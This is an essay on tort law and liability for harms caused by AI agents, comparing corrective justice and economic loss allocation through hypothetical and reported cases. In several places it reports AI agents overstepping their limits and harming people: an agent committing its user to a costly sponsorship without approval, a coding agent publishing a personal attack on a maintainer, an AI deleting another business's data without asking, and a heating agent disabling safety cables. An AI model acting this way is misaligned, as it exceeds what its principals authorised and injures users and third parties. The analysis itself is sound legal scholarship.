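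Calabresi adds that market economies already treat most bad decisions this way. Someone whose shoe business fails bears the loss, whether or not they should have known it would fail. The comparison gives strict liability only limited support, because the shoe seller mainly loses money that they or their lenders chose to risk, while the courier never agreed to take part in the deployer's business.

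American courts generally impose strict liability only if an activity is both highly dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. His earlier model helps to explain why, because in it the benefit of strict liability depends on how much harm remains after reasonable care, and an activity doesn't become safer just because many people do it. If courts came to regard AI agents as common, the requirement would become a serious obstacle to strict liability claims about them.

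These results depend on simplifying assumptions. Shavell's 1980 comparison leaves out administrative costs and risk aversion and assumes that injurers can pay what they owe. If a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, even strict liability might not make it careful enough.

### The victim's own care

Victims can often prevent accidents too. A company can protect its systems against an agent that might break in, and a pedestrian can avoid an icy street. If the injurer had to pay for every loss in full, victims would have no financial reason to take such steps. The law can give them one through contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing, or comparative negligence, under which a careless victim and a careless injurer share the loss.

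Strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence can lead both sides to take the right amount of care if the court sets the victim's standard correctly. Victims take care to avoid losing their claim, and injurers take care because they expect to pay. Under negligence, the court only needs to set the injurer's standard correctly. Injurers then take care to avoid liability, and victims take care because they expect to bear any remaining losses.

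Neither rule leads both sides to the right level of activity. Under negligence, drivers drive too much. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, pedestrians who cross roads carefully can count on compensation, so they walk too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can solve this problem. Each group chooses the right level of activity only if it bears the whole loss from accidents, but the two groups can't both bear all of it. A lawmaker therefore has to decide whose activity is more important to control.

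This argument favours strict liability when the person harmed is a bystander. The courier cannot know which buildings use an AI agent and can hardly plan a route around them, while the deployer decides where its agent runs.

The analysis changes when the victim is a customer, as in Shavell's example of food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, the choice of liability rule hardly matters, because they treat the risk as part of the price and avoid dirty kitchens. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for being cleaner than its rivals, so without liability it would take too little care. Either negligence or strict liability would correct this. If diners misjudge even the average, only strict liability leads them to buy the right number of meals, because the price then includes the expected cost of illness. AI agents are new, and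 people who buy services that use them probably resemble the diners who misjudge the risk.

### Why this injurer should pay this victim

Courts do not search for the cheapest cost avoider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that victims sue the people they believe injured them and argue that those people wronged them, not that the defendant could have reduced the total cost of accidents most cheaply. Coleman points out that the cheapest cost avoider may not even be a party to the lawsuit. If the courier sues the building's manager, the court decides whether the manager must pay, even if a company outside the lawsuit could have prevented the fall for less.

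Weinrib (2002), in *Deterrence and Corrective Justice*, thinks the problem goes deeper than a mismatch between theory and practice. He quotes Posner's early remark that paying the damages to the plaintiff is, "from an economic standpoint, a detail," whereas in corrective justice that payment is the central purpose. Weinrib also cites a proposal by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che under which the defendant would pay more than the victim's loss, the victim would receive less, and the state would keep the difference.

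Shavell's own solution to the problem of activity levels is to have drivers pay the state for the harm they cause and pedestrians bear their own losses. Each side would then face the full cost of accidents, so both would choose the right amount of care and activity. In the careless case, the developer would pay $200,000 to the treasury and the courier would get nothing. The math is correct, but few people would say that the developer had settled its debt.

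The economists' practical reply, that lawsuits are a convenient way to enforce safety, depends on what the alternative would cost. Coleman describes an ideal system that would penalize everyone who took unjustified risks, but catching every careless driver might take a police officer at every intersection. Lawsuits provide private enforcement that the state could not afford to replace. Posner makes a similar criticism of Calabresi's idea of replacing damages with "tort fines", because victims would no longer have a reason to sue and the government would have to take over enforcement.

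Posner also denies that tort cases are limited to two parties. For example, someone hit by a drunk driver whose car had defective tyres would sue both the driver and the tyre manufacturer. This partly answers Coleman's point about missing parties, since the courier could sue the developer, the deployer and the user together. It doesn't answer Weinrib, because the courier would still have to show that each had done wrong.

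Coleman replies that if the courier's claim is justified as private enforcement, it is a compromise that would lose its purpose if a better tool came along. Such a tool is easy to imagine for AI agents, because software can record their actions. If a regulator could check every agent's logs cheaply and fine every careless company, the economic reason for letting the courier sue would largely disappear. Coleman thinks we would also lose the important question of whether an injury is one person's problem to address because that person wronged another. He extends the criticism to his own early work, in which he tried to add justice to Calabresi's theory but still thought of accidents mainly in terms of cost.

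Calabresi (2014), in *A Broader View of the Cathedral*, replies that nobody can identify a private wrong without first making a public decision about what people may do to one another and at what price. People come to rely on that decision, and Calabresi accepts that their expectations have a value of their own. But he thinks a society could abolish the link between injurer and victim, as New Zealand has for personal injuries, and still keep an essential part of tort law, the collective decision about what someone must pay for causing a loss without the other person's consent. In his 2005 essay, he also raises the possibility that the link survives because trial lawyers make money from it and have the political power to protect it.

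Economic analysis explains judges' reasoning poorly, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading it as a proposal for reform. That reading suits AI agents, because legislators writing new rules for them don't have to copy the reasoning that judges developed for other accidents. They still have to decide whether Coleman is right about what victims would lose.

### Attempts to combine the theories

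Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* begins by giving accident law two goals, justice and the reduction of costs, but it says very little about justice apart from a category he called "other justice". This category covered any goal outside his analysis that might lead people to veto a system that would otherwise keep costs low. For example, a city might reduce the total cost of accidents by gritting pavements only in rich districts, where people lose more in wages when they fall, but many residents would still reject the plan.

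Calabresi has since admitted that his treatment of justice was "quite inadequate". Posner complains that Calabresi never clearly specified the justice constraint and rarely applied it. Coleman finds it unclear whether justice limits the pursuit of lower costs or is another goal to balance against them. The difference could decide a case. A large enough reduction in accidents can justify strict liability for a blameless company if justice is one goal among several, but no reduction can if justice forbids making that company pay.

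The American tort scholar Gary Schwartz proposed a closer combination in a 1997 article, *Mixed Theories of Tort Law*. He argued that supporters of each theory have reasons to welcome the other. Anyone who thinks it unjust to injure people through carelessness should want fewer such injuries, and the threat of liability prevents some of them. In the careless case, the prospect of having to compensate couriers might have led the managers to delay the release, and the courier would then have suffered no injustice. When the threat of liability fails to prevent an injury, supporters of deterrence can accept corrective justice as a complement.

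Weinrib agrees with part of this but denies that deterrence and corrective justice can both determine what counts as a wrong. Correlativity requires a reason that applies to both parties at once, which deterrence cannot supply because it concerns what will influence the developer. Weinrib sees no common measure by which a court could weigh the two kinds of reason against each other. He also does not think it would help to use corrective justice to link the parties and deterrence to decide what they owe each other, because the rules would then keep the form of a dispute between two people without the reasoning that justifies that form.

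Weinrib does accept a combination in which the ideas apply in a fixed order. Corrective justice first determines what counts as a wrong, and the state then turns these norms into public law and enforces them, partly to deter people from committing wrongs. Weinrib takes this structure from Kant's example of a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another man off a floating plank to save himself. Kant thought the sailor did wrong but that a court should not punish him, because the threat of a later execution can't deter someone about to drown.

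This version is coherent, but it limits economists to studying how well liability prevents wrongs. They could not use their results to define reasonable care. It also gives courts too little guidance on new technology. A judge deciding how long a developer should test an agent will almost certainly consider what testing costs and how many injuries it prevents, whether or not those considerations fit Weinrib's idea of a relationship between two parties.

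Schwartz cared less about unity than Weinrib did, and legislators have even less reason to insist on it. Legislators can make companies pay for careless releases both because victims deserve repair and because payment encourages care, without reducing one reason to the other. *Legal Pluralism in Tort Law Theory* defends theories that balance several goals. But anyone who takes this approach needs a way to decide what to do when the goals conflict.

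The case in which everyone was careful could produce such a conflict. Reducing costs favours making the deployer pay if it is best placed to find the next hidden fault. On Weinrib's ordering, liability has nothing to deter unless the deployer wronged the courier. Both theories can support making the deployer pay only if a company that took every reasonable precaution can still owe the courier repair.

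## What it means for fault to be diffuse

When an AI agent hurts someone and nobody seems to be at fault, it may be that nobody was, that somebody was but the victim can't prove it, or that several people were each a little at fault. These cases cause different problems for corrective justice and efficient loss allocation, but people who write about AI liability often treat them as the same.

If nobody was at fault, as when every party took due care, there is no wrongdoer to hold liable under corrective justice. Efficient loss allocation doesn't depend on fault, so it can still place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider.

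If the testers' report never comes to light, a court can't tell the careless case from the all-careful case. Under corrective justice the developer still owes the courier $200,000, but nobody can enforce the debt. Hidden carelessness is also a problem on the economic view, because a developer that expects its carelessness to stay hidden has too little reason to be careful. The developer should pay under both theories, and only the evidence is missing. An argument for strict liability that rests on hidden fault is therefore about proof, and it doesn't show that a company that was careful should pay.

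In the scattered-fault case there are several possible wrongdoers, and corrective justice has to divide one debt among them. Economists have trouble applying the Hand formula here because the value of each fix depends on what the other parties do. Fixing any one of the three lapses would have prevented the fall, so each fix looks well worth its cost if the other two lapses are taken as given, but it would have prevented nothing if the other two parties could be relied on. A building manager who assumed that the deployer would send urgent warnings at once had little reason to worry about a label like "aux 3". Whether each party was careless therefore depends on what it could reasonably expect of the others.

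### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody is at fault dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that learn while they operate. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
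2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and the operating manual passes control to the operator. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour in response to its surroundings. Its manufacturer can't fully check what it has learned, and its operator can't predict what it will do.
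4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control.
5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. Such errors are unavoidable because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias also thinks that human supervision is often impossible and that society won't give up such machines.

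The argument treats moral and legal responsibility together, but its premise about control is much more plausible for moral blame than for legal liability. An employer has to pay when its delivery driver runs a red light, even though it had no control over the driver at that moment. Someone who accepts every step of the argument about blame can still think the lift company should pay, if there is another good reason to make it do so.

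The inference from a lack of prediction to a lack of control is also doubtful. The manufacturer couldn't predict that particular wait, but it decided how much to test the lift, what limits to build in and whether to sell it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. In another footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical prediction as no help in assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best is no guarantee against errors. Statistics may not help decide who is to blame for one particular wait, but negligence law is about risks, and the probability in the Hand formula is a statistic of this sort.

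### Foreseeable in kind but not in detail

Lawyers have a similar dispute about foreseeability. A negligence claim normally fails if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen the harm, and whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how the court describes it. It was foreseeable that an agent told to cut an energy bill might leave some safety equipment off, but not that a routine restart would leave the heating cables off.

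*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues for judging foreseeability by the broader description of the harm. Misuse and plain malfunctions raise few difficulties. Alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it, are harder because they are foreseeable as a class but very hard to foresee individually. Lior thinks it fair to judge companies by the class, because they know about the problem and sell their systems anyway. Otherwise they could use the alignment problem to escape liability altogether. Existing American law lets courts do this, since juries don't have to find that the exact course of events was foreseeable.

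Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives another reason to put the burden on developers. AI agents are opaque and unpredictable partly because developers chose designs that perform well over ones that are easier to understand, and it would be unfair to let developers use that opacity and unpredictability as a defence. For personal injuries, Abungu wants courts to accept as a general matter that autonomous agents may hurt people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, which would settle whether the developer owed a duty of care. Courts would still examine the facts closely to decide whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

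The word "chose" may be too strong. Matthias suggests that no safe alternative may exist for some tasks, in which case the developer's only choice was whether to release the system. That choice can support making the developer answer for the risk, but it doesn't show that the developer was careless.

Describing the harm broadly can make it foreseeable, but doesn't establish that anyone was at fault. In the all-careful case, the developer foresaw that an agent might switch off safety equipment and tested for it. The deployer foresaw it too and blocked the agent from doing it. The courier could show that the harm was foreseeable and still lose, because both companies took reasonable care to prevent it.

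Scholars disagree about whether releasing an AI agent can itself be negligent. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law can't address behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, because a court can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that an activity can itself be negligent if nobody can do it without unreasonable risk to others. In a 1951 English case about a passer-by hit by a cricket ball, one judge said that if a ground was too dangerous for cricket, people shouldn't play there. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers that had defended themselves against claims over misaligned behaviour by calling it impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers facing such claims had all said that they took reasonable precautions.

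This seems right, and it makes the responsibility gap much smaller. A company that releases an agent with a large, poorly understood danger can't call itself careful just because it had no way to reduce it. But some agents will be worth releasing despite a small remaining risk, and when one of them hurts somebody, there may be no fault.

### When the victim cannot prove fault

If the testers' report stays hidden, the courier can show that the cables were off and that an AI agent controlled them, but not what the developer did wrong. An American judge can end a case before it reaches a jury if the claimant has no evidence of carelessness.

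To deal with this, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine. If the courier showed that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, that alone would be enough evidence of breach for the case to go to the jury and for the jury to find for the courier. Negligence law already has a similar rule, res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that ordinarily happen because someone was careless. Many American states also have one for products that plainly malfunction.

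Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests two tests: whether the behaviour would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, or whether it violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. A chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide would meet both. The heating agent would probably meet only the second, since a building manager who asks for lower bills doesn't expect to save money by leaving the pavement to freeze.

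The doctrine relies on inferring the developer's fault from the malfunction. When a model behaves very badly, the developer probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. The doctrine would also help claimants who can't find an expert witness. Many people who understand these models used to work for the companies that make them, and some probably still own shares in those companies. Independent testers depend on the same companies for access to the models.

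The burden on a careful developer depends on the doctrine's strength. In the milder version, the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to, so a developer with good test records has a fair chance of winning. In a stronger version, the developer has to prove that it was careful and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Either version will sometimes make a blameless developer pay by mistake, but the developer holds the records that could prevent the mistake. A supporter of corrective justice can therefore accept the doctrine more easily than strict liability, which would make the developer pay even if everyone knew it was blameless.

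One drawback is that claimants who can win without investigating have less reason to investigate, so the public may learn less about how developers behave. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks it is wrong to make an injured person with a good claim bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit. Claimants would also still have a reason to investigate, because evidence of bad conduct can increase the damages. Several lawsuits over suicides already allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short to release a chatbot sooner.

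The courier would also have to prove causation. Even if the developer did too little testing, often nobody can say whether more would have found the flaw. Ramakrishnan points out that courts relax the ordinary standard of proof in such cases. In a 1998 case, Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

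Sometimes a victim doesn't know whose agent did the damage, as Hugging Face didn't at first. For these cases Lior suggests market share liability, under which each company in an industry pays according to its share of the market. A California court introduced the rule for victims of DES, a drug whose harm appeared only years later. Courts have been reluctant to extend it, partly because it assumes all the companies sold the same product. AI models are not interchangeable, so a developer with an unusually safe model would pay for its rivals' mistakes.

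### Where the agent left its task

The malfunction doctrine would be less useful in the scattered-fault case. The agent's odd behaviour suggests that the developer is at fault, but the deployer's late warning and the user's vague label contributed just as much. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, similarly objects that Lior's broad view of foreseeability helps to show that somebody owed a duty of care but not how to divide the fault.

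Yao would have courts search the agent's log, the timestamped record of its instructions, actions and approvals, for the point where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. The idea draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together, in which each person's plans have to fit with the other's. Yao doesn't think AI agents share plans in this sense, but users often treat them as if they did, and harm can follow when the agent's actions no longer fit the user's plan. Yao matches each kind of interaction to a rule courts already have for people whose joint plans go wrong.

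| What happened | Closest existing rule | Who would usually be liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user controlled each step | Defective products and failure to warn | The manufacturer, if the tool was defective |
| The user set a goal and the agent chose the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| The agent gave advice and a person acted on it | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The person, if the system was open about its uncertainty; otherwise the developer may be |
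| The agent pursued a goal that nobody had given it | An employee's "frolic" | The developer |

A frolic is an employee's substantial departure from the job for personal purposes. If a delivery driver takes the van to visit a friend in another town and hits someone there, the employer is usually not liable. Yao argues that a user is likewise not liable when an agent leaves its task to pursue a goal of its own.

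To tell drift from a bad choice of means, a court would check whether the logged steps connect the harmful act to the user's goal. It would also check whether the agent had permission for that act and whether it should have asked first. Yao would require confirmation before any step that is irreversible, affects third parties or has legal consequences.

Yao takes the example of Sebastian Heyneman from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

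Yao does not count the sponsorship as drift, because the agent was pursuing Heyneman's goal of getting to Davos, though by means he had never approved. The developer or deployer may be liable if it let the agent commit users to large payments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman might share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent spend his money as it chose.

The other case is harder to classify. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and had not read the post before it was published. Yao divides the incident into stages. The operator first set a lawful goal and left the means to the agent. The agent moved towards drift when it responded to the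 rejection by attacking a person. It then published the post without anyone's approval, which raises the question of why its design allowed that. The operator's share of the fault depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer that allowed publication without review may still be the main party at fault.

In the scattered-fault case, the agent switched off "aux 3" to cut the energy bill, so it had not departed from its task. But switching it off could affect third parties, and nobody confirmed that step. The deployer's decision to hold its warnings until morning therefore looks more serious than the user's vague label. In the all-careful case, the log would show only a routine restart, and a court would probably find no departure from the task.

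The comparison with independent contractors is weaker than it looks. A client who hires a contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods, but the victim can sue the contractor. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao shifts the liability to the company that built or deployed it without proper limits. That may be the right result, but it follows from the missing limits, which a court could treat as ordinary negligence or a design defect without comparing the agent to a contractor.

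Lior rejects the idea of a frolic because an AI agent exists only to carry out tasks for others and has no private life. On this view, the people behind the agent should answer for everything it does, and if several of them controlled it, each should be liable for the whole loss. The disagreement may matter less in practice, because Lior looks for whoever had the most influence over the agent, which for new kinds of agent will often be the developer. It would matter for an operator who deployed an agent and stopped monitoring it.

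The framework also has practical problems. The company most likely to face a claim usually controls the log, so Yao suggests that courts should hold missing or selective records against the company. Users may habitually approve confirmation requests without reading them. Nobody has yet tested the framework against real court decisions.

### Dividing one loss of $100,000

A court couldn't determine how much each party should pay from a perfect log alone. American juries often express fault in percentages, which courts then convert into money under legal rules. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury puts 10% of the fault on the victim, 20% on the deployer of an AI system and 70% on its user.

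Comparative negligence reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault, leaving $90,000, while contributory negligence gives the same victim nothing. Many states use a compromise that bars a claim only if the victim's share reaches about half.

Other rules decide how the defendants share what is left. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $90,000 from either defendant, who can then try to recover part of it from the other. Some states let the victim collect the full amount only from a defendant with more than half of the fault. If both defendants can pay, the victim receives the same total under either rule. If one has no money, the victim loses that defendant's share under proportionate liability but can still collect it from the other defendant under joint and several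 liability.

| Rules | Victim receives if both can pay | Victim receives if the user has no money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability only from 51% of the fault | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

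A deployer with 20% of the fault may have reason to pay 90% of the loss, though this can seem unfair. When an accident would not have happened without every party's lapse, as in the courier's case, each party caused all of the harm. If the user can't pay, someone else has to bear the missing $70,000, and corrective justice gives a reason to place that loss on the careless deployer rather than an innocent victim.

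That reason is weaker if the victim was careless too. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, divides the missing money among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The deployer was twice as much at fault as the victim, so it would cover two-thirds of the $70,000, and the victim would receive about $66,667 in all.

None of these rules allows the AI system its own share of fault. If courts treated the system as the deployer's employee, they would add its share to the deployer's. A Pennsylvania court did this with a human employee in 2021. The jury had assigned 19% of the fault to the employee and 45% to the employer. The combined 64% put the employer above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

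### How mock jurors moved the blame

Jurors may want to blame the AI system even when the law doesn't allow it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes instead. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each two of four invented cases in which someone had lost $100,000.

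The case closest to an AI agent accident involves two neighbours, a restaurant owner and the owner of an online electronics shop, whose businesses share a web server. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It finds that the server is full and, without asking, deletes old data, most of which turns out to belong to the shop. The shop owner had ignored two emails recommending backups. The other three cases involve a cloned voice used in a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan and a leaked book manuscript.

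Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some of the rules for calculating what each party owes from its share of the fault, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed the resulting amounts.

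In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. The share was 37% in the deleted-data case but under 10% in the weight-loss case, where the system had given a suitable warning. Some participants treated the system almost as an independent person. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35% but added that it could do only what the deployer allowed. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the one in the experiment.

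The share of this blame that moved to users and victims depends on the starting point for the comparison. In the manuscript case, three participants each began by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, then removed the AI system in different ways.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
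| B | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Participant A gave the AI system's whole share to the deployer. If that is right, B and C both shifted some of the deployer's blame to the victim and the user. But B only scaled up the three remaining shares to total 100%, which left the balance between them almost unchanged. C moved blame towards the victim and the user by any measure. Under comparative negligence and proportionate liability, the victim's total damages would be $75,000 with C's answer, compared with $90,000 with A's. If the user had no money, the victim would get $30,000 instead of $55,000.

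Nguyen and colleagues collected 97 sets of answers that assigned some fault to the AI system. Blame leaked in 73% of them when measured against A's approach and in 27% when measured against B's. The higher figure depends on the assumption that the deployer should take on all of the AI system's fault, which is disputed. The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame to users and victims once they can no longer blame the machine. One participant, however, wrote that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

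In the third phase, the researchers checked whether participants would adjust their findings to get a result they liked. For example, a juror who learned that a victim with 50% of the fault gets nothing might lower the figure to 49%. One participant did that, but such changes were rare. Among people who had learned about a rule with a sharp cut-off, 3.9% of answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 2.3% in a group that had not learned about the rule. Those who crossed it and gave a reason usually offered a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money.

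Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability should apply to anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Victims could then collect from a deployer even if jurors had shifted its blame to a user who could not pay. This rule would not help when the blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 24% of the answers by the higher measure.

The experiment is weak evidence about real juries. Participants needed a university degree and a long record of completing online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. They read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. The 97 sets of answers about leaking blame came from only 74 people. Every participant went through the first two phases in the same order, and no comparison group simply answered twice, so some of the change in answers may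 have come from people reconsidering. Listing the AI system as a possible culprit may also have encouraged people to blame it, and a real verdict form would not list it.

In all four cases a single company had developed and deployed the AI system, so the results don't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer, as they would have to do for the courier.

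## Whether justice can require payment without fault

In the all-careful case, the three companies took reasonable care, so there is no fault to divide, but the courier still has a broken hip and a $200,000 loss. Huberman states the usual conclusion of corrective justice, that someone who causes harm without breaching a duty has not infringed the victim's rights and so has no wrong to repair. Economists have reasons for making a careful company pay, such as discouraging activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully. It is less clear whether justice between the company and the courier could require payment.

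At least one court has required something similar. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) discusses a 1910 Minnesota case about a ship that stayed tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm. The storm beat the ship against the dock and did $500 worth of damage. The court made the shipowner pay, even though it agreed that the captain had acted reasonably because putting out to sea would have been foolhardy.

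If the captain did nothing wrong, something else must have created the debt. Richard Epstein, George Fletcher, Tony Honoré and Gregory Keating each have a different view of what that could be.

### Causing the harm

Epstein, an American legal scholar, argued in 1973 that the shipowner should pay because it caused the damage. In his view, people who harm others should pay unless they have a specific defence, such as that the victim agreed to the risk. If the shipowner had also owned the dock, it would have saved its ship and paid for the dock itself. Epstein saw no reason why it should do better because the dock belonged to a stranger. Likewise, if the heating agent had let the pipes freeze in its user's own building, the user would have treated the burst pipes as a cost of using the agent. It seems odd that the user should avoid this cost when the agent hurts a passer-by instead.

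Critics reply that causation can't show who should pay, because every accident has many causes. The courier, for example, would not have fallen without walking down that street. Epstein answered by narrowing the meaning of causation. On his account, people cause harm by using force on someone, frightening them, compelling a third person to hurt them, or creating a dangerous condition that injures them. When a driver runs over a pedestrian, only the driver has used force on someone. Stephen Perry published a well-known critique of the theory in 1988. In *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, Epstein replies that a rigorous idea of causation is logically possible and workable in practice.

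Even so, the courier's case is awkward for Epstein. Nobody hit the courier, and the frost made the ice. The agent only removed a protection. The pavement would have been just as icy if the building had never had heating cables, and few people would then say that the building's manager had caused the fall. To say that the agent caused it, a court has to assume that passers-by were entitled to rely on the cables, which is a judgement about rights. *Richard Epstein and the Cold War in Torts* (2011) draws on Epstein's 1973 article for a theory of tort law based on wrongs, and the courier's case suggests why it is natural to read the article that way.

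Epstein also relied on older English law, which often made people pay for harm regardless of fault. *Richard Epstein, strict liability, and the history of torts* concludes that later research has not overturned this part of his case. This shows that strict liability has a long history, but an old rule can still be unjust.

### Imposing an unusual risk

Fletcher argues that the shipowner owed the money because its ship put the dock at a risk that the dock did not impose in return. He holds that victims may recover for injuries caused by a non-reciprocal risk, one that differs in kind from the risks they impose on the defendant and is greater in degree. This applies however useful the defendant's activity is. If two sailors had tied their ships to the same buoy, each would have endangered the other about equally, and neither would owe the other anything unless negligent.

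The same principle explains why American law, as Fletcher described it, made pilots strictly liable for damage on the ground but not for mid-air collisions. A plane can fall on a house that poses no danger to it, whereas two planes endanger each other. Fletcher thought people must put up with the risks they all impose on one another, such as those of ordinary driving.

Fletcher measures risks against those that people in a community already share, so it is not enough that the courier can do nothing to the deployer that compares with icing over a pavement. An owner is strictly liable for damage done by a wild animal but not by a pet, because most households create risks like those of a pet. Buildings with human caretakers also endangered pedestrians, because caretakers sometimes forgot to switch the heating on. If the agent fails less often, its risk is hard to call excessive.

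The principle would also give victims less protection as AI agents spread. If shops, households and courier firms all ran agents that could injure strangers, their risks might cancel out, and victims would lose their claims just as accidents became more common. Fletcher could reply that the risks are still unequal, because a courier's agent that only answers email doesn't put anyone at risk of physical injury. Courts would then have to compare what different people's agents can do.

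Fletcher's theory would also excuse the deployer from paying, even for a non-reciprocal risk, if it could not have known about the risk. As with foreseeability in negligence, whether the excuse applies depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. But a broad description helps the courier more here than in negligence, because the courier does not also have to prove carelessness.

### Owning the outcome

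Honoré, an Oxford legal scholar, argued in 1988 that people are responsible for the results of what they do, even when luck plays a part. A footballer gets the credit for a goal that takes a lucky bounce, and a firm keeps the profit when a risky product happens to sell. People who accept good results that depend on luck can't disown the bad ones. Honoré compared acting to placing a bet, and thought it fair to hold people responsible for results only if those with ordinary abilities win more than they lose over time.

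Companies that run AI agents meet this condition better than most individuals do, because they use the same agent thousands of times and keep the gains. But the courier also took a chance by going out on a freezing night. If both sides are responsible for how their choices turned out, that responsibility alone can't justify moving the loss from one to the other. Honoré accepted that legal liability needs something more, either fault or an activity with a special danger. Nobody was at fault in the all-careful case, so liability would require a special danger, which raises Fletcher's problem of deciding which risks are special.

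### Profiting from the risk

Keating, an American legal scholar, looks at the business as a whole. A deployer that runs agents in thousands of buildings can expect a few people to get hurt every winter, however careful it is. The deployer earns fees and its customers get lower energy bills. Under negligence, the people who get hurt bear the whole loss from accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Keating thinks this is unfair, because those who profit from a risk should bear its costs. If the deployer pays the courier and recovers the money through its fees, the people who benefit from the service pay for the accident.

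This argument doesn't depend on the deployer having done anything wrong. It applies much more strongly to a large business than to someone who runs a single agent at home and has no customers to share a $200,000 loss.

An American court expressed a related idea in a case Huberman describes. A drunk Coast Guard sailor turned wheels on the wall of a drydock, and the ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The court made the government pay, citing a "deeply rooted sentiment" that a business should answer for accidents characteristic of its activities. But the sailor had been careless, so the court was deciding who should pay for a wrong that somebody had committed, whereas Keating's principle would apply even if nobody had done anything wrong.

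That makes it look like distributive justice. On Gardner's test, corrective justice gives something back, but the deployer's customers have taken nothing from the courier. If benefit is the reason to pay, tenants whose rent fell should contribute too, and so should other deployers whose agents happened to hurt nobody that winter. Huberman similarly objects to proposals that weaken the fault requirement, arguing that if the defendant did not wrong the victim, it is unfair to put the loss on that defendant alone when many others profit from the same activity.

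Keating answers that an act can be conditionally wrong. The captain was free to use the dock as long as the shipowner paid for the damage, but refusing to pay would have wronged the dock's owner. Likewise, the deployer may run its agent as long as it pays the people the agent injures. If it refuses to pay the courier, it commits a wrong, and the courier has a claim for repair.

This makes the courier's final claim corrective. But the condition rests on a distributive view about who should bear the burdens of a useful activity. Corrective justice often depends on distribution in this way, since the law has to settle who owns what before taking something can count as theft. Because of that dependence, though, corrective justice alone doesn't require the deployer to pay. A legislature that accepted Keating's principle could instead tax every deployer and compensate the courier from the proceeds.

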